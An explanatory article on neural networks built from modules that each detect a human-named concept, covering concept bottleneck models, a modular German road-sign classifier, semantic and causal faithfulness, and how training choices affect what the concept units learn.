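# Neural networks built from modules that each recognise a human-specified concept

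## What does it mean for a module to recognise a concept?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a training procedure sets from examples. Most networks that classify images take in pixels and output an answer, and no part in between is designed to correspond to anything a person could name. A smaller family of networks works in two stages. First, parts called modules each detect one concept, which is a property that people chose and named beforehand. Then another part, called the aggregator, computes the answer from the modules' outputs.

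A classifier can turn a photograph of a road sign directly into a label such as "speed limit 120". *Towards Engineered Safe AI with Modular Concept Models* (Heidemann, Kurzidem et al., 2024) proposes a different design for German traffic signs. The classifier first lists which concepts are present or absent, such as a round shape, a red border, a white background, the digits 0, 1 and 2, and no digit 5. An aggregator then picks the sign that fits the list. A person can read the list to see why the answer was 120, while the direct classifier offers nothing comparable. However, the explanation can only be as detailed as the concepts on the list. This list records which digits are present but not their order, so a limit of 210 would produce the same entries. The aggregator can still identify the sign because Germany has no 210 sign.

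### Layers, units, losses and gradients

A network processes an image in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it and computes a new list. The first layer receives the colour values of the pixels, and the last gives a score for every possible answer. Each number a layer computes is the activation of one unit, or neuron. Typically, a unit multiplies each incoming number by a parameter called a weight, adds up the products and replaces a negative total with zero. In image networks, many units apply the same small set of weights, called a filter, at different positions in the picture. *DeepFace* (Taigman, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes a nine-layer face-recognition network, built at Facebook, with more than 120 million parameters. The network's first layer has 32 filters, each covering a patch of 11 by 11 pixels.

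During training, the loss measures how wrong the network's answer is. Taigman and colleagues used a common loss, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network assigns to the correct answer. If *p* is 0.9, the loss is about 0.11, and if *p* is 0.1, the loss is about 2.30. The gradient of the loss lists, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter alone changed slightly. Backpropagation computes these rates, working from the last layer back to the first. Training then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many images.

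End-to-end training uses only a loss on the final answer. For the road sign, the loss has a term for "speed limit 120" but none for red borders. A unit in a middle layer may learn to respond to red borders if that lowers the loss, but training doesn't favour the border over another cue that lowers the loss equally well.

The phrase "end-to-end" also has a broader sense. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025) count "end-to-end differentiability" among the defining properties of networks with built-in explanations, meaning that gradients can pass through the whole network. A network with this property is still not trained end-to-end in the narrower sense if its training combines a task loss, which penalises wrong final answers, with a concept loss, which penalises each wrong concept prediction.

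### Four things called modules

The word "module" was in use before the work on concepts, and in a looser sense. *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks* (Amer and Maul, 2019) defines a network as modular if its connections allow it to be divided into subnetworks. One measure it describes is the share of all connections that fall within the subnetworks, minus the share expected if the connections were random. A network could score well on this measure even if none of its subnetworks did a job that a person could name. So when an author uses the word "module", it helps to ask what the module physically is and what determines its job.

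In the road-sign design, each module is a whole network that takes the image and outputs a number for one concept. Developers can retrain or replace a module without changing the rest.

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) reserved one unit for each concept in a network whose earlier layers are shared by all these units. They used ten units for clinical signs in knee x-rays, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and 112 for attributes of birds in photographs, such as wing colour.

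A concept in a shared network may also correspond to a direction. If a layer has 500 units, its output is a list of 500 numbers, or a point in a space of 500 dimensions. A direction assigns a fixed weight to each number, and the weighted sum indicates how strongly the concept is present. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) represent concepts this way in a language model, and strengthen or suppress a concept with an edit along its direction. A module of this kind has no boundary within the layer, because it shares every unit with the modules for other concepts.

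In neural module networks, which Jacob Andreas and colleagues developed for answering questions about images, a module is a reusable operation. A "find" module takes a word and an image and marks where in the image the thing is. To answer whether the truck is left of the sign, the network would run "find" twice, with a different word each time, and pass both results to another module that compares positions. The name "find" describes a procedure, so checking it means checking whether the procedure works for whatever word it is given, which is harder than checking a detector for red borders.

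Some modules are experts, which are blocks of parameters inside a larger network. A small component called a router selects which experts process a given input, and the network adds up their weighted outputs. Designers choose the number and size of the experts but usually let training determine what each one does. If an expert has a descriptive name, someone probably added it after training.

### Concepts chosen in advance and concepts found later

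A person chooses the concept before training the module. For example, they might choose "red border", label training images for it, and adjust the module, which is part of a network, until its output agrees with the labels. The module's concept accuracy is how often its output matches the labels on new images, whereas task accuracy is how often the network's final answers are right.

Ordinary end-to-end networks sometimes develop units that respond to nameable concepts, even though nobody specified those concepts. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) surveys methods for finding these units. The best known is network dissection, by David Bau and colleagues, which starts with images in which people have outlined every instance of a concept, such as a head. For a given filter, the method marks every position where the activation exceeds a threshold. It then divides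 the area that is both marked and outlined by the area that is marked, outlined or both, with each area totalled over all the images. If 100 positions are marked, 80 are outlined and 60 are both, the ratio is 60/120, or 0.5. If the ratio exceeds a chosen cut-off, the filter counts as a head detector.

The concepts found this way may not match ones that people have words for. Lee and colleagues report that descriptions matched filters better when researchers allowed logical combinations of concepts. They give the example "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", which people would probably not think to specify for a module in advance.

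A probe is a small classifier that researchers fit to a trained network. To probe for red borders, they run images with and without red borders through the network, record the activations of one layer, and train the probe to tell the two sets of activations apart. This leaves the network unchanged, so it is a post-hoc explanation. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about red borders, but not that later layers use it, a distinction that both Lee and colleagues and Madsen and colleagues stress. For example, the activations of a sign classifier might well let a probe tell dusk from noon, even though a sign's class doesn't depend on the time of day.

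Probes can also recover concepts less accurately than units reserved for them. Koh and colleagues fitted linear probes, which can only use weighted sums of activations, to an end-to-end bird classifier. The probes got 9.3% of the bird attributes wrong, while networks with reserved concept units got between 3.1% and 3.4% wrong. On knee x-rays, the probes' typical error was 0.68, against 0.53 to 0.54 for the reserved units. A network can evidently be good at a task without holding the experts' concepts in an easily readable form. A more flexible probe might have done better, but it would also have made it less clear whether the network or the probe had recognised the concept.

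### Attribute classifiers, their defeat and their return

Computing an answer from named properties was a leading method in face recognition before deep networks. Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009), in *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, trained 65 separate classifiers for describable traits such as smiling, eyeglasses or a round jaw. To decide whether two photographs showed the same person, their system computed the 65 scores for each face, and a final classifier compared the two lists. The system was right on 83.62% of the pairs in Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard benchmark, which was more than any earlier method. The accuracy of the individual trait classifiers ranged from 64% for wavy hair to 95.5% for whether the photograph was in colour.

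Kumar and colleagues also built "simile" classifiers for cues that are hard to put into words, such as a mouth resembling that of a particular reference person. These reached 84.14% accuracy without any named traits. Combining them with the named-trait classifiers gave 85.29%, so the named traits had left out some useful information.

*Learning to Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer* (Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling, 2009) used named attributes to recognise kinds of animal for which the system had no training images, which an ordinary classifier cannot do. Lampert and colleagues assembled over 30,000 pictures of 50 animal classes and a table linking the classes to 85 attributes. After detectors for stripes and hooves have been trained on other animals, the system can use a written description to recognise a zebra, without photographs of zebras to train on.

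The accuracy record then passed to a network trained without attribute labels. Taigman and colleagues trained it to identify more than 4,000 people from four million photographs, and it reached 97.35% on the benchmark that Kumar and colleagues had used. The error rate had fallen from 14.7% to under 3% in five years. The newer system also had vastly more data and used a 3D model to turn each face to the front before the first layer, so the gap does not measure how much accuracy is lost by using named concepts. Still, such results left the impression, as Koh and colleagues describe it, of a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Models built on named concepts remained in use mainly where training examples were scarce.

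Models with a separate concept-detecting step returned around 2018, when researchers started to use deep networks for that step. Koh and colleagues point to systems from that year for diagnosing retinal disease, answering questions about images and retrieving images by content. In 2020 they introduced the name "concept bottleneck model" for a network that predicts a list of concepts and computes its answer from those predictions alone. On knee x-rays, such models did about as well as an end-to-end network. On bird species, the best of them misclassified 19.9% of photographs, compared with 17.5% for the end-to-end network.

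### Semantic and causal faithfulness

Building concepts into a network does not guarantee that an explanation in those concepts is true, and Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against assuming so without checking. An explanation can be plausible and still misdescribe the model, which they think may be the worst case of all when the explanation has legal consequences. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes faithfulness as a form of accuracy, and one can only assess it against a definite claim.

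The explanation "Speed limit 120, because the sign has a red border" implies that the output named "red border" encodes whether the sign has a red border. If it does, the explanation is semantically faithful. The explanation also implies that the answer depends on that output, so that changing the output would change the answer as the explanation implies. If so, the explanation is causally faithful. An explanation can be faithful in one of these senses but not the other.

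*What You See Is What You Certify* (Ngo, Nguyen Duc and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of a model whose concept values determine its answer but don't reliably match the concepts they are named after. The dataset contains computer-drawn birds in 50 classes, each a unique combination of five parts. The model takes in the whole picture and outputs a value for each part, and a fixed table then returns the class that fits those values, so the step from parts to answer can be fully inspected. On classes from the training set, the model got each part right 94% to 99% of the time. On held-out classes, which combine familiar parts in new ways, its accuracy fell to 81% for wings and 26% for tails.

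In one example, the model was shown a bird of class 24, which differs from class 10 only in its wing. The model output the wing that had appeared with that beak during training, so the table returned class 10. Changing the "wing" output by hand would have changed the answer exactly as the table prescribes, but the model had guessed that output from the rest of the bird. Among pictures of held-out classes where the parts the model output matched only one class, that class was wrong 93% of the time.

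A module can be highly accurate on familiar images while detecting a different concept from the one specified. In real photographs of German signs, the octagon and the word "STOP" always occur together, so a module trained on either label could be detecting the other. *Attack logics, not outputs* (2026) avoids this problem by using 7,227 artificial images that mix shapes, colours and symbols freely, including a blue, diamond-shaped stop sign.

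The opposite failure occurs when a network predicts a concept accurately but does not use that prediction to reach its answer. This can happen in the multi-task models that Koh and colleagues discuss, in which one branch predicts the concepts and another predicts the answer from the same shared layers. Suppose the "bone spur" output of such a model is almost always right. On one x-ray, a radiologist notices that the supposed spur is an artefact of the image, so she sets the output to "absent" and recomputes the answer, a step called an intervention. The severity grade does not change, because the network computes it through a side channel, a path from input to answer that bypasses the named concepts. "Severe, because of bone spurs" is therefore a wrong explanation of how the network reached the grade. Such models are still attractive because they can be accurate. On the bird photographs,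 the multi-task model had an error rate of 16.2%, lower than that of the end-to-end network and of every concept bottleneck model in the comparison.

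## How can each module be trained as a separate network?

The most direct way to give every concept a module is to train a separate network for each concept and connect the networks only through their outputs. Heidemann and colleagues built their road-sign classifier this way for safety engineering reasons. Developers of a safety-critical car component repeatedly test it, look for the cause of each failure and change something. If the component is one large classifier, every change means retraining all of it, and fixing one failure can cause another. Separate networks would let engineers change one part at a time.

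### Choosing the concepts

The photographs come from the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a public collection of about 50,000 images in 43 classes. Each image is labelled with the name of its sign but not with concepts. Heidemann and colleagues started from a list of concepts for these signs in *Dependency Decomposition and a Reject Option for Explainable Models* (Kronenberger and Haselhoff, 2020), which includes main and border colours, shapes, digits, and symbols such as a bicycle or a traffic light. They extended the list to 43 concepts, which matches the number of classes only by chance. They also made a table that lists, for each class, the concepts that the sign must show and those it must not.

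An image's concept labels can come from the row for its class, so nobody has to label 50,000 photographs one by one. But some labels will be false. If a branch hides the exclamation mark on a warning sign, the image is still labelled as having one.

Before any training starts, the table shows which signs the classifier is likely to confuse. The Hamming distance between two classes is the number of concepts on which their rows differ. "Speed limit 20" and "speed limit 30" differ in the digit 2 and the digit 3, so their distance is 2. If the distance is 1, a single wrong module output can make the outputs for one sign match the other sign's row.

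The first version of the table had one concept for all triangles, which made the Yield sign, a white triangle with a red border and no symbol, easy to confuse with warning signs. The 15 triangular warning signs are also white with a red border, and 14 of them add exactly one symbol concept, so they were at distance 1 from Yield. If the exclamation-mark module failed to detect the mark on a General caution sign, the model would classify the sign as Yield. If a symbol module detected a symbol that wasn't there, the model could classify a Yield sign as a warning sign, which might be dangerous in a self-driving car.

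However, the Yield triangle points down and the warning triangles point up, so Heidemann and colleagues replaced the triangle concept with two, one for each direction, which brought the total to 44. Yield and General caution now differ in the exclamation mark, the upward triangle and the downward triangle, so their distance is 3. If one of these outputs is wrong, the list is still closer to the correct row, differing from it in one place and from the other row in two. The Pedestrians and Children crossing signs remain at distance 1, but confusing them would probably do no harm.

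To check the effect without training any image network, the team randomly flipped up to 5% of the entries in correct concept lists and passed the lists to several aggregators. With the original table, accuracy fell noticeably faster on Yield than on other signs. Training the aggregator on lists that contained errors helped most classes but not Yield. With two triangle concepts, accuracy on Yield became much more robust to errors and the other classes hardly changed.

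Random flips are a milder test than real errors, though, because they affect each concept separately. The two triangle concepts record the same fact, and a blurred photograph could cause errors in both modules. Ngo and colleagues observed such shared errors on traffic signs from around the world whose combinations of properties were missing from the training set. Their model named a sign only if its outputs fitted exactly one row of the table. In 29 cases, at least two outputs contradicted every other row, and all 29 answers were wrong despite this seemingly good evidence. In 16 of these cases, one network had misread both the pictogram and the text.

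With a larger set of signs, the rows also tend to differ in fewer properties. Ngo and colleagues' table has five properties per sign: shape, border colour, background colour, pictogram and text. Of its 244 distinct rows, 218 differ from some other row in only one property. The table was also hard to get right. They first filled it in by rule from the names of the signs, then changed 728 of the 2,000 entries after comparing it with photographs, including entries for the yellow, diamond-shaped warning signs of the Americas and Australia.

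### From concept outputs to a sign

Each module outputs a number between 0 and 1, and the aggregator uses 44 such numbers to choose one of 43 signs. Heidemann and colleagues compared three aggregators. A decision tree applies a sequence of tests, each on a single concept, and a random forest combines the results of many trees. Both have to learn their tests from examples. The third, nearest centroid, needs no training here. It treats each row of the table as a point whose coordinates are zeros and ones, and picks the class whose point is closest to the module outputs.

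Suppose the photograph shows a General caution sign and the modules output 0.9 for the triangle, 0.95 for the red border and 0.4 for the exclamation mark. The row for General caution has a 1 for all three concepts, while the row for Yield has 1, 1 and 0. The squared distance to a row is the sum of the squared differences between the outputs and the row's entries. Now suppose two modules replace the triangle module and output 0.9 for "up" and 0.1 for "down".

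| Concepts | Squared distance to General caution | Squared distance to Yield | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One triangle concept | 0.01 + 0.0025 + 0.36 = 0.3725 | 0.01 + 0.0025 + 0.16 = 0.1725 | Yield (wrong) |
| Upward and downward triangles | 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.0025 + 0.36 = 0.3825 | 0.81 + 0.81 + 0.0025 + 0.16 = 1.7825 | General caution (right) |

The example leaves out the concepts for which both signs have the same entry, because they would add the same amount to both distances. A concept that General caution has and Yield lacks, with output *c*, adds *c*² to the distance from Yield and (1 − *c*)² to the distance from General caution, a difference of 2*c* − 1. An output of 0.5 therefore adds equally to both distances, and no single concept can contribute more than 1 to the difference in either direction. In the second row of the table, the two triangle concepts contribute 0.8 each in favour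 of General caution and the exclamation mark contributes 0.2 against it, giving a net lead of 1.4.

Even if the exclamation-mark module had output 0, General caution would still have scored 0.6 higher than Yield. It would have tied with other warning signs whose symbol modules also output 0. The aggregator would have identified a warning sign but not which one, a much less dangerous mistake than classifying it as Yield.

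Task accuracy was 96.01% for nearest centroid, 96.27% for decision trees and 96.53% for random forests when the trained modules' outputs were rounded to 0 or 1. With unrounded outputs, it was 97.66%, 96.10% and 97.04%, so nearest centroid, the aggregator that had learned nothing from examples, was the most accurate. Rounding can discard useful evidence. If the outputs for the digits 2 and 3 are 0.45 and 0.1, rounding makes both 0 and leaves a tie between speed limits 20 and 30, whereas the unrounded outputs make 20 the clear choice. However, unrounded outputs can also carry information beyond the named concept, which is called leakage, and Heidemann and colleagues did not test for it.

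Nearest centroid always returns a sign, however far the outputs are from every row. An aggregator could instead return no answer. Kronenberger and Haselhoff accept a predicted class only if the detected concepts match that class and no other. If the model predicts a speed limit of 80 but detects no digit 8, they reject the prediction. With their best model, this check rejected 11.72% of the signs, and accuracy on the rest was 99.35%, compared with 98.04% without the check.

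### Training and repairing the modules

Each of the 44 modules is a ResNet-18, a widely used image network with 18 layers, trained to detect one concept. Heidemann and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of a module's accuracy on images with the concept and on images without it. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading because many concepts are rare. Only 90 test images show an arrow pointing to the bottom left, so a module for that concept that always output "absent" would almost always be right, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%.

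The mean score over all modules was 97.55%. The module for the bottom-left arrow had the lowest score, 83.3%, which is what a module would get if it found 60 of the 90 arrows and never gave a false alarm. The module for the word "STOP" had the highest, 99.996%, but a module that detected octagons would have scored just as well.

To show that developers can repair a single module, the team retrained four weak ones with extra photographs from African, Arabic and Belgian collections. Balanced accuracy, averaged over ten training runs, rose for all four:

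| Module | German images only | With extra images |
|---|---|---|
| Exclamation mark | 91.05% | 95.52% |
| Arrow to the bottom left | 84.45% | 89.17% |
| Curve to the left | 93.73% | 96.75% |
| Roundabout arrows | 95.67% | 97.58% |

Task accuracy rose from 97.66% to 97.83%, a small gain that may be partly due to chance. The accuracy of the left-curve module, for example, had a standard deviation of about 10 points between runs on the German images, and there is only one task accuracy for each set of modules. Of the four modules, only the one for exclamation marks improved by more than a standard deviation.

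The experiment shows that the repair needed little data preparation. The Arabic collection has no exclamation marks and the Belgian one has no bottom-left arrows, so each module used only the collections that contained its concept. An end-to-end classifier would have needed one merged collection with matching classes. A single network for all concepts would also be awkward, though somewhat less so than Heidemann and colleagues argue. They say that every added image would need a label for every concept, but training can leave missing labels out of the concept loss, as Ngo and colleagues did for bird parts they had erased from a picture. New images would still change the layers that all the concepts share, so developers would have to test every concept again.

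Each module can also have its own safety requirement. Developers could require a very low error rate from the modules that distinguish Yield from the warning signs, and accept more errors from the one that distinguishes Children crossing from Pedestrians. They could then test each module against its own requirement, but they would still need to test the whole classifier, because darkness or dirt on the lens could make several modules fail at once. Repairing one module may also affect more than that module if the aggregator is a decision tree, because the tree's questions were fitted to the old outputs, but a nearest-centroid aggregator avoids this problem.

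It is harder to say how much accuracy the design loses, because Heidemann and colleagues trained no end-to-end network for comparison. On the same benchmark, Kronenberger and Haselhoff's plain classifier reached 92.20% accuracy, and their best model, which used predicted concepts as well as the image to choose a class, reached 98.04%. But the plain classifier had about 290,000 parameters and their other models had more than 4.6 million, so the extra size may account for much of the difference. All the modules in these models also shared their early layers, so the results don't show how training each module as a separate network affects accuracy.

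### What separate networks cost

A ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, so 44 of them have nearly 500 million. A car would have to run all 44 on every sign. In *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023) concede that using one network per concept is "not particularly efficient" and that this limits its use in real-time applications. They think the extra computation is acceptable in fields such as medical imaging if it makes predictions safer.

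Separate networks also cannot share what they learn. In a shared network, the layers that detect edges and curves learn from every concept's labels, while a separate module for a rare symbol learns only from that symbol's labels. But sharing can also do harm, which the 2023 experiments measured with computer-drawn scenes. Each scene contained two to four solid shapes, chosen from six kinds that included cubes, cones and toruses (rings). In each of 15 training sets, one pair of shapes always appeared together or not at all, a pattern absent from the test scenes.

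When the pair was the cube and the torus, a shared network's accuracy on cylinders fell to 77.2%, even though cylinders were not in the pair. A separate cylinder network was 21.1 points more accurate. Heidemann and colleagues suspect that cubes and cylinders depend on similar features, which the shared network presumably never learned because it could detect cubes by looking for the torus.

Separate training raised cube accuracy by only 0.1 points, from 44.0% in the shared network to 44.1%. If no training image shows a cube without a torus, the network cannot learn from the labels which of the two to detect, and extra parameters don't add that information. The same applies to the octagon and the word "STOP".

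If some training images show one shape without the other, developers can give those images more weight in the loss. In a training set where cubes and cones usually but not always appeared together (a correlation of 0.89), a weight of 12 raised the cube network's accuracy from 91.9% to 95.2%. Kronenberger and Haselhoff instead created the missing images. The "priority road" sign is the only square sign with a yellow centre, so they drew square signs in other colours. Artificial signs made up about 39% of their data.

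Ngo and colleagues later compared separate and shared networks on their drawn birds. They trained one ResNet-18 for each of the five parts, giving each network the whole picture as input. On familiar classes, the separate networks led to the right class 73.0% of the time, against 69.6% for the shared network. The difference was larger on new combinations, where separate networks cut the share of wrong answers from 93.3% to 33.0% when the outputs fitted exactly one class. On real traffic signs in new combinations, the share fell only from 99.8% to 92.2%.

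So separate training helped, but a module that receives the whole bird can still predict its part from the others. Many of the pictures lack some parts, so a model that read every visible part perfectly would be right only about 72% of the time on familiar classes. The separate networks did slightly better than that, which suggests that they predicted some missing parts from the rest of the bird.

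Their labels had contributed to this, because they were based on the class and included parts that the picture did not show. Ngo and colleagues then retrained the networks on visible parts only, and ignored the output for any part that a part-finding network had not located. Wrong answers on new combinations fell from 33.0% to 5.6%. The road-sign modules could have a similar weakness wherever a label records a hidden symbol.

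Cropping the picture worked even better. When each network received only a cut-out of its own part, about 0.5% of the answers were wrong, compared with 0.9% for a single network that processed the five cut-outs one after another. Most of the benefit therefore came from restricting the input, and giving each part its own parameters added little. Five small cut-outs contain fewer pixels than one full picture, and the whole system, including the part finder, needed at most 2.4 times the computation of one ResNet-18.

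Cropping also has drawbacks. Training requires pictures with the parts marked, which is easy for drawn birds but laborious for photographs. Accuracy on familiar classes was only 60.5%, partly because the networks could no longer use context to fill in missing parts. On new combinations of real traffic signs, 67% of the answers were still wrong, mostly because the networks misidentified pictograms. On familiar signs, all of these designs were wrong only about 1% of the time when they gave an answer. An accuracy of 97.66% on familiar German signs is therefore a poor guide to accuracy on new combinations.

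Fraunhofer IKS, the institute where Heidemann and colleagues developed the design, offers it to companies for image classification beyond road signs and birds, and advertises that they can reuse the concept models. *Modular Neural Network Approaches for Surgical Image Recognition* (Ben Salem, Bennani and colleagues, 2023) describes a less closely related design, with separate ResNet-18 networks trained on pictures from inside the wrist. The first network decides whether a ligament structure is healthy, and if it is not, the second chooses one of three stages of instability.

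A single network classified 97.6% of 252 test images correctly. The two networks together reached 98.81%, making three errors instead of six, when the system weighted the second network's output by the first's confidence. How the task was divided also mattered: a version with a separate network for each pair of stages reached only 94.4%. The modules in all these versions detect diagnoses rather than visible signs of disease, so "unstable, stage 3" repeats the answer without giving a reason. Ben Salem and colleagues had to add heatmaps, a post-hoc explanation, to find out which areas of the image had influenced the result.

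### Essence neural networks

Developers can also train much smaller parts separately, down to single units. Blazek and Lin (2020) build what they call essence neural networks this way in *A neural network model of perception and reasoning*, without sending gradients through the whole network. In *Explainable neural networks that simulate reasoning*, Blazek and Lin (2021) criticise ordinary deep networks as "pattern-matching black boxes". They want every unit in their own networks to have a definite job from the start.

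The procedure begins by clustering the training examples of each class into groups of similar ones, which Blazek and Lin call subconcepts. In their illustration, the class "fruit" contains a group of apples, and "vegetable" has groups of its own. For each pair of groups from different classes, a standard method called a support vector machine then finds the flat boundary that separates the two with the widest possible gap.

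Each boundary becomes a unit in the first layer. The unit computes σ(*w*·*x* + *b*), where *x* is the input, the weights *w* and the number *b* set the boundary, and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) maps the result to between 0 and 1. The output is near 1 when the input lies well on one group's side of the boundary, and near 0 when it lies well on the other's. A second round of support vector machines combines these comparisons into one unit for each group and discards those that contribute little. A third round combines the groups into one unit for each class.

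One experiment used 56 training images of 28 by 28 pixels, each with a single white horizontal or vertical stripe spanning the image. Each stripe formed its own group, which gave 28 × 28 = 784 comparisons between a horizontal and a vertical stripe. The trained network classified the orientation of short lines, diagonal lines and box outlines without error, although these were unlike any of its training images. A network of the same size trained by gradient descent misclassified 7.3%, 31.7% and 32.8% of these images, respectively.

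The results on ordinary images were more even. On handwritten digits, the basic version misclassified 2.73% of the test images, while its gradient-trained counterpart misclassified 1.62%. A larger version that applied small filters across the image misclassified 0.86%, compared with 0.93% for its counterpart, but took about two hours to train rather than 50 minutes. So separately trained units can make a competitive digit classifier, at least for small images in ten classes.

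The jobs of these units are clear, but the groups behind them were found by clustering, not chosen by people. The digit network had 60 groups for ten digits. A person may see a style of handwriting in a group's average image, but they have to name it afterwards, and there may not be a name that fits. When Blazek and Lin deleted the group units one by one, the network lost the ability to recognise first one digit and then another, while the gradient-trained network deteriorated haphazardly. This is evidence that the units divide the work by class, which helps in locating a fault, but it doesn't show that any group matches a human concept. The later steps would work equally well with groups that people had chosen and labelled, and Blazek and Lin mention that future versions could include prior human knowledge.

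## How does concept training of one shared network differ from end-to-end training?

A single network can hold the modules for all the concepts, which takes far less computation than running 44 separate networks. Koh and colleagues build one by making a small change to an ordinary image classifier. They resize one layer to have one unit per concept and add a concept loss. The layers up to and including these units form a function *g*, which turns an image *x* into a list of concept predictions. The layers after them form the aggregator *f*, so the whole network computes *y* = *f*(*g*(*x*)).

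An end-to-end network can have the same layers as a concept-trained one, including the narrow layer. The two differ in which losses produce the gradients that reach the units in that layer, and therefore in what those units learn to detect.

### Four ways to train the same layers

Koh and colleagues compared four kinds of training. In the table below, *c* is the list of true concepts for an image, *y* is the true answer, *T* is the task loss, and *C* is the concept loss summed over all concepts.

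| Training | What it minimises over the training images | Gradients that reach the concept units |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (end-to-end) | *T*(*f*(*g*(*x*)), *y*), adjusting *f* and *g* together | Task loss only |
| Independent | *C*(*g*(*x*), *c*), adjusting *g*; separately, *T*(*f*(*c*), *y*), adjusting *f* | Concept loss only |
| Sequential | *C*(*g*(*x*), *c*), adjusting *g*; then *T*(*f*(*g*(*x*)), *y*), adjusting only *f* | Concept loss only |
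| Joint | *T*(*f*(*g*(*x*)), *y*) + *λC*(*g*(*x*), *c*), adjusting *f* and *g* together | Both |

In independent training, the aggregator learns from true concepts and receives the predictions of *g* only when the network is in use. For birds, it learns from attribute lists and species names, without any photographs.

Sequential training first fits *g* to the concept labels and then freezes it. The aggregator is then trained on *g*'s predictions for the training images, so it can adapt to their errors. For example, it can give less weight to the "bone spur" unit if that unit is unreliable.

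In joint training, the gradients of the task loss pass back through the aggregator into the concept units and the layers before them. The number *λ* sets how much the concept loss counts. Joint training approaches standard training as *λ* goes to zero, and sequential training as *λ* grows very large.

### How the task loss can pull a unit away from its label

Suppose an x-ray shows no bone spur, so the concept's true value is 0, but the severity grade is 1 because of damage that no concept on the list describes. The "bone spur" unit outputs *ĉ*, and the aggregator doubles it to predict the grade. If both losses are squared errors, the joint loss is (2*ĉ* − 1)² + *λĉ*².

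The derivative of this loss with respect to *ĉ* is 4(2*ĉ* − 1) + 2*λĉ*. Setting it to zero gives the output with the lowest loss, *ĉ* = 2/(4 + *λ*).

| *λ* | Best output *ĉ* (true concept: 0) | Predicted grade 2*ĉ* (true grade: 1) | Task loss | Concept loss before weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |

With concept loss alone, the best output would be 0, which matches the label but gives a grade of 0. The task loss raises the output because falsely indicating a bone spur brings the grade closer to the true grade. If a radiologist then corrected the unit to its true value of 0, the grade would also fall to 0, making it less accurate.

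The example keeps the aggregator fixed and uses a single image. In a real network, the aggregator changes too, and the same unit has to work for thousands of images, so its output may end up much closer to the label. But the two losses can still conflict whenever the concepts leave out something the answer depends on, which can cause leakage.

### Knee x-rays and birds

Koh and colleagues tested the four kinds of training on two tasks. In one, the network graded the severity of osteoarthritis from 0 to 3 using knee x-rays. The x-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, which followed people who had osteoarthritis of the knee or a high risk of developing it. The data had 36,369 observations of 4,172 patients. Each observation was of one knee at one time, and no patient appeared in both the training and the test set.

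Radiologists had assessed 18 signs of the disease besides the grade. Eight of them were absent from at least 95% of the training x-rays, and including them made the predicted grades less accurate, so the team left them out. The other ten describe bone spurs, hardened bone and narrowed joint space in different parts of the knee.

Some of these labels were assumptions. Radiologists had assessed only the joint space in patients whose knees both stayed below grade 2 on the original five-level scale, and the team set all the other signs to zero. For these patients, "no bone spur" means only that the disease was mild or absent. This probably made the grade easier to predict from the concepts than if radiologists had fully assessed every knee.

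The bird collection has 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Crowdworkers without expert knowledge of birds had labelled each photograph for 312 attributes, and they sometimes disagreed, for example on whether a belly was red or reddish-brown. The team therefore gave all photographs of a species the same labels, decided by majority vote within that species. They kept the 112 attributes that were present in at least ten species. As with the road signs, some of the resulting labels are false, for example where males and females look different.

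Before this training, both networks had learned to classify everyday photographs. The knee network was a ResNet-18 with an aggregator of three small layers. The bird network was the larger Inception-v3, with an aggregator that only computed weighted sums. For joint training, the team chose the *λ* that gave the best task accuracy while keeping concept accuracy high, which was 1 for knees and 0.01 for birds. The bird value applies to each of 112 concept losses, so their combined weight is 1.12.

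Each knee error in the next table is a root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared difference between prediction and label. Each bird error is the percentage of predictions that were wrong.

| Training | Knee grade | Bird species | Knee concepts | Bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 0.529 | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 0.527 | 3.4% |
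| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 0.543 | 3.1% |
| Standard | 0.441 | 17.5% | 0.680 (probe) | 9.3% (probe) |
| Standard, without the narrow layer | 0.443 | 17.3% | – | – |

On knees, sequential and joint training gave slightly more accurate grades than standard training. Independent training's advantage was too small to be clear, given how much its results varied between runs. On birds, all three concept training methods did worse than standard training, though joint training came within 2.4 percentage points. The standard network lost almost no accuracy when its information passed through a layer of 112 units, so the extra errors on birds must come mainly from making those units match the attributes rather than from having so few of them.

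Joint training also gave the lowest concept error on birds, probably because every bird of a species has the same attribute labels, so learning to recognise the species also helps to predict its attributes. Knee x-rays with the same grade can have different concept labels, and joint training did slightly worse on those concepts.

The concept errors of the standard networks come from linear probes, and other measures show the same gap between these probes and the concept units. The average correlation between predicted and true knee concepts was 0.72 for the probes and 0.84 for the concept units. On birds, the average F1 score was 0.77 for the probes and 0.92 for the concept units. F1 combines the share of an attribute's detections that are correct with the share of its actual occurrences that are detected.

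The team also probed a self-explaining neural network, which learns its own intermediate features through training that favours diverse and stable ones. The knee concepts were no easier to recover from this network, with an error of 0.676.

### Less data and different backgrounds

Concept labels can also reduce the number of images needed. On knee images, sequential training with about a quarter of the data did as well as standard training with all of it. The benefit was smaller on bird photographs. Joint and standard training were the most accurate there at every amount of data, and joint training was only slightly ahead of standard training when there were few photographs.

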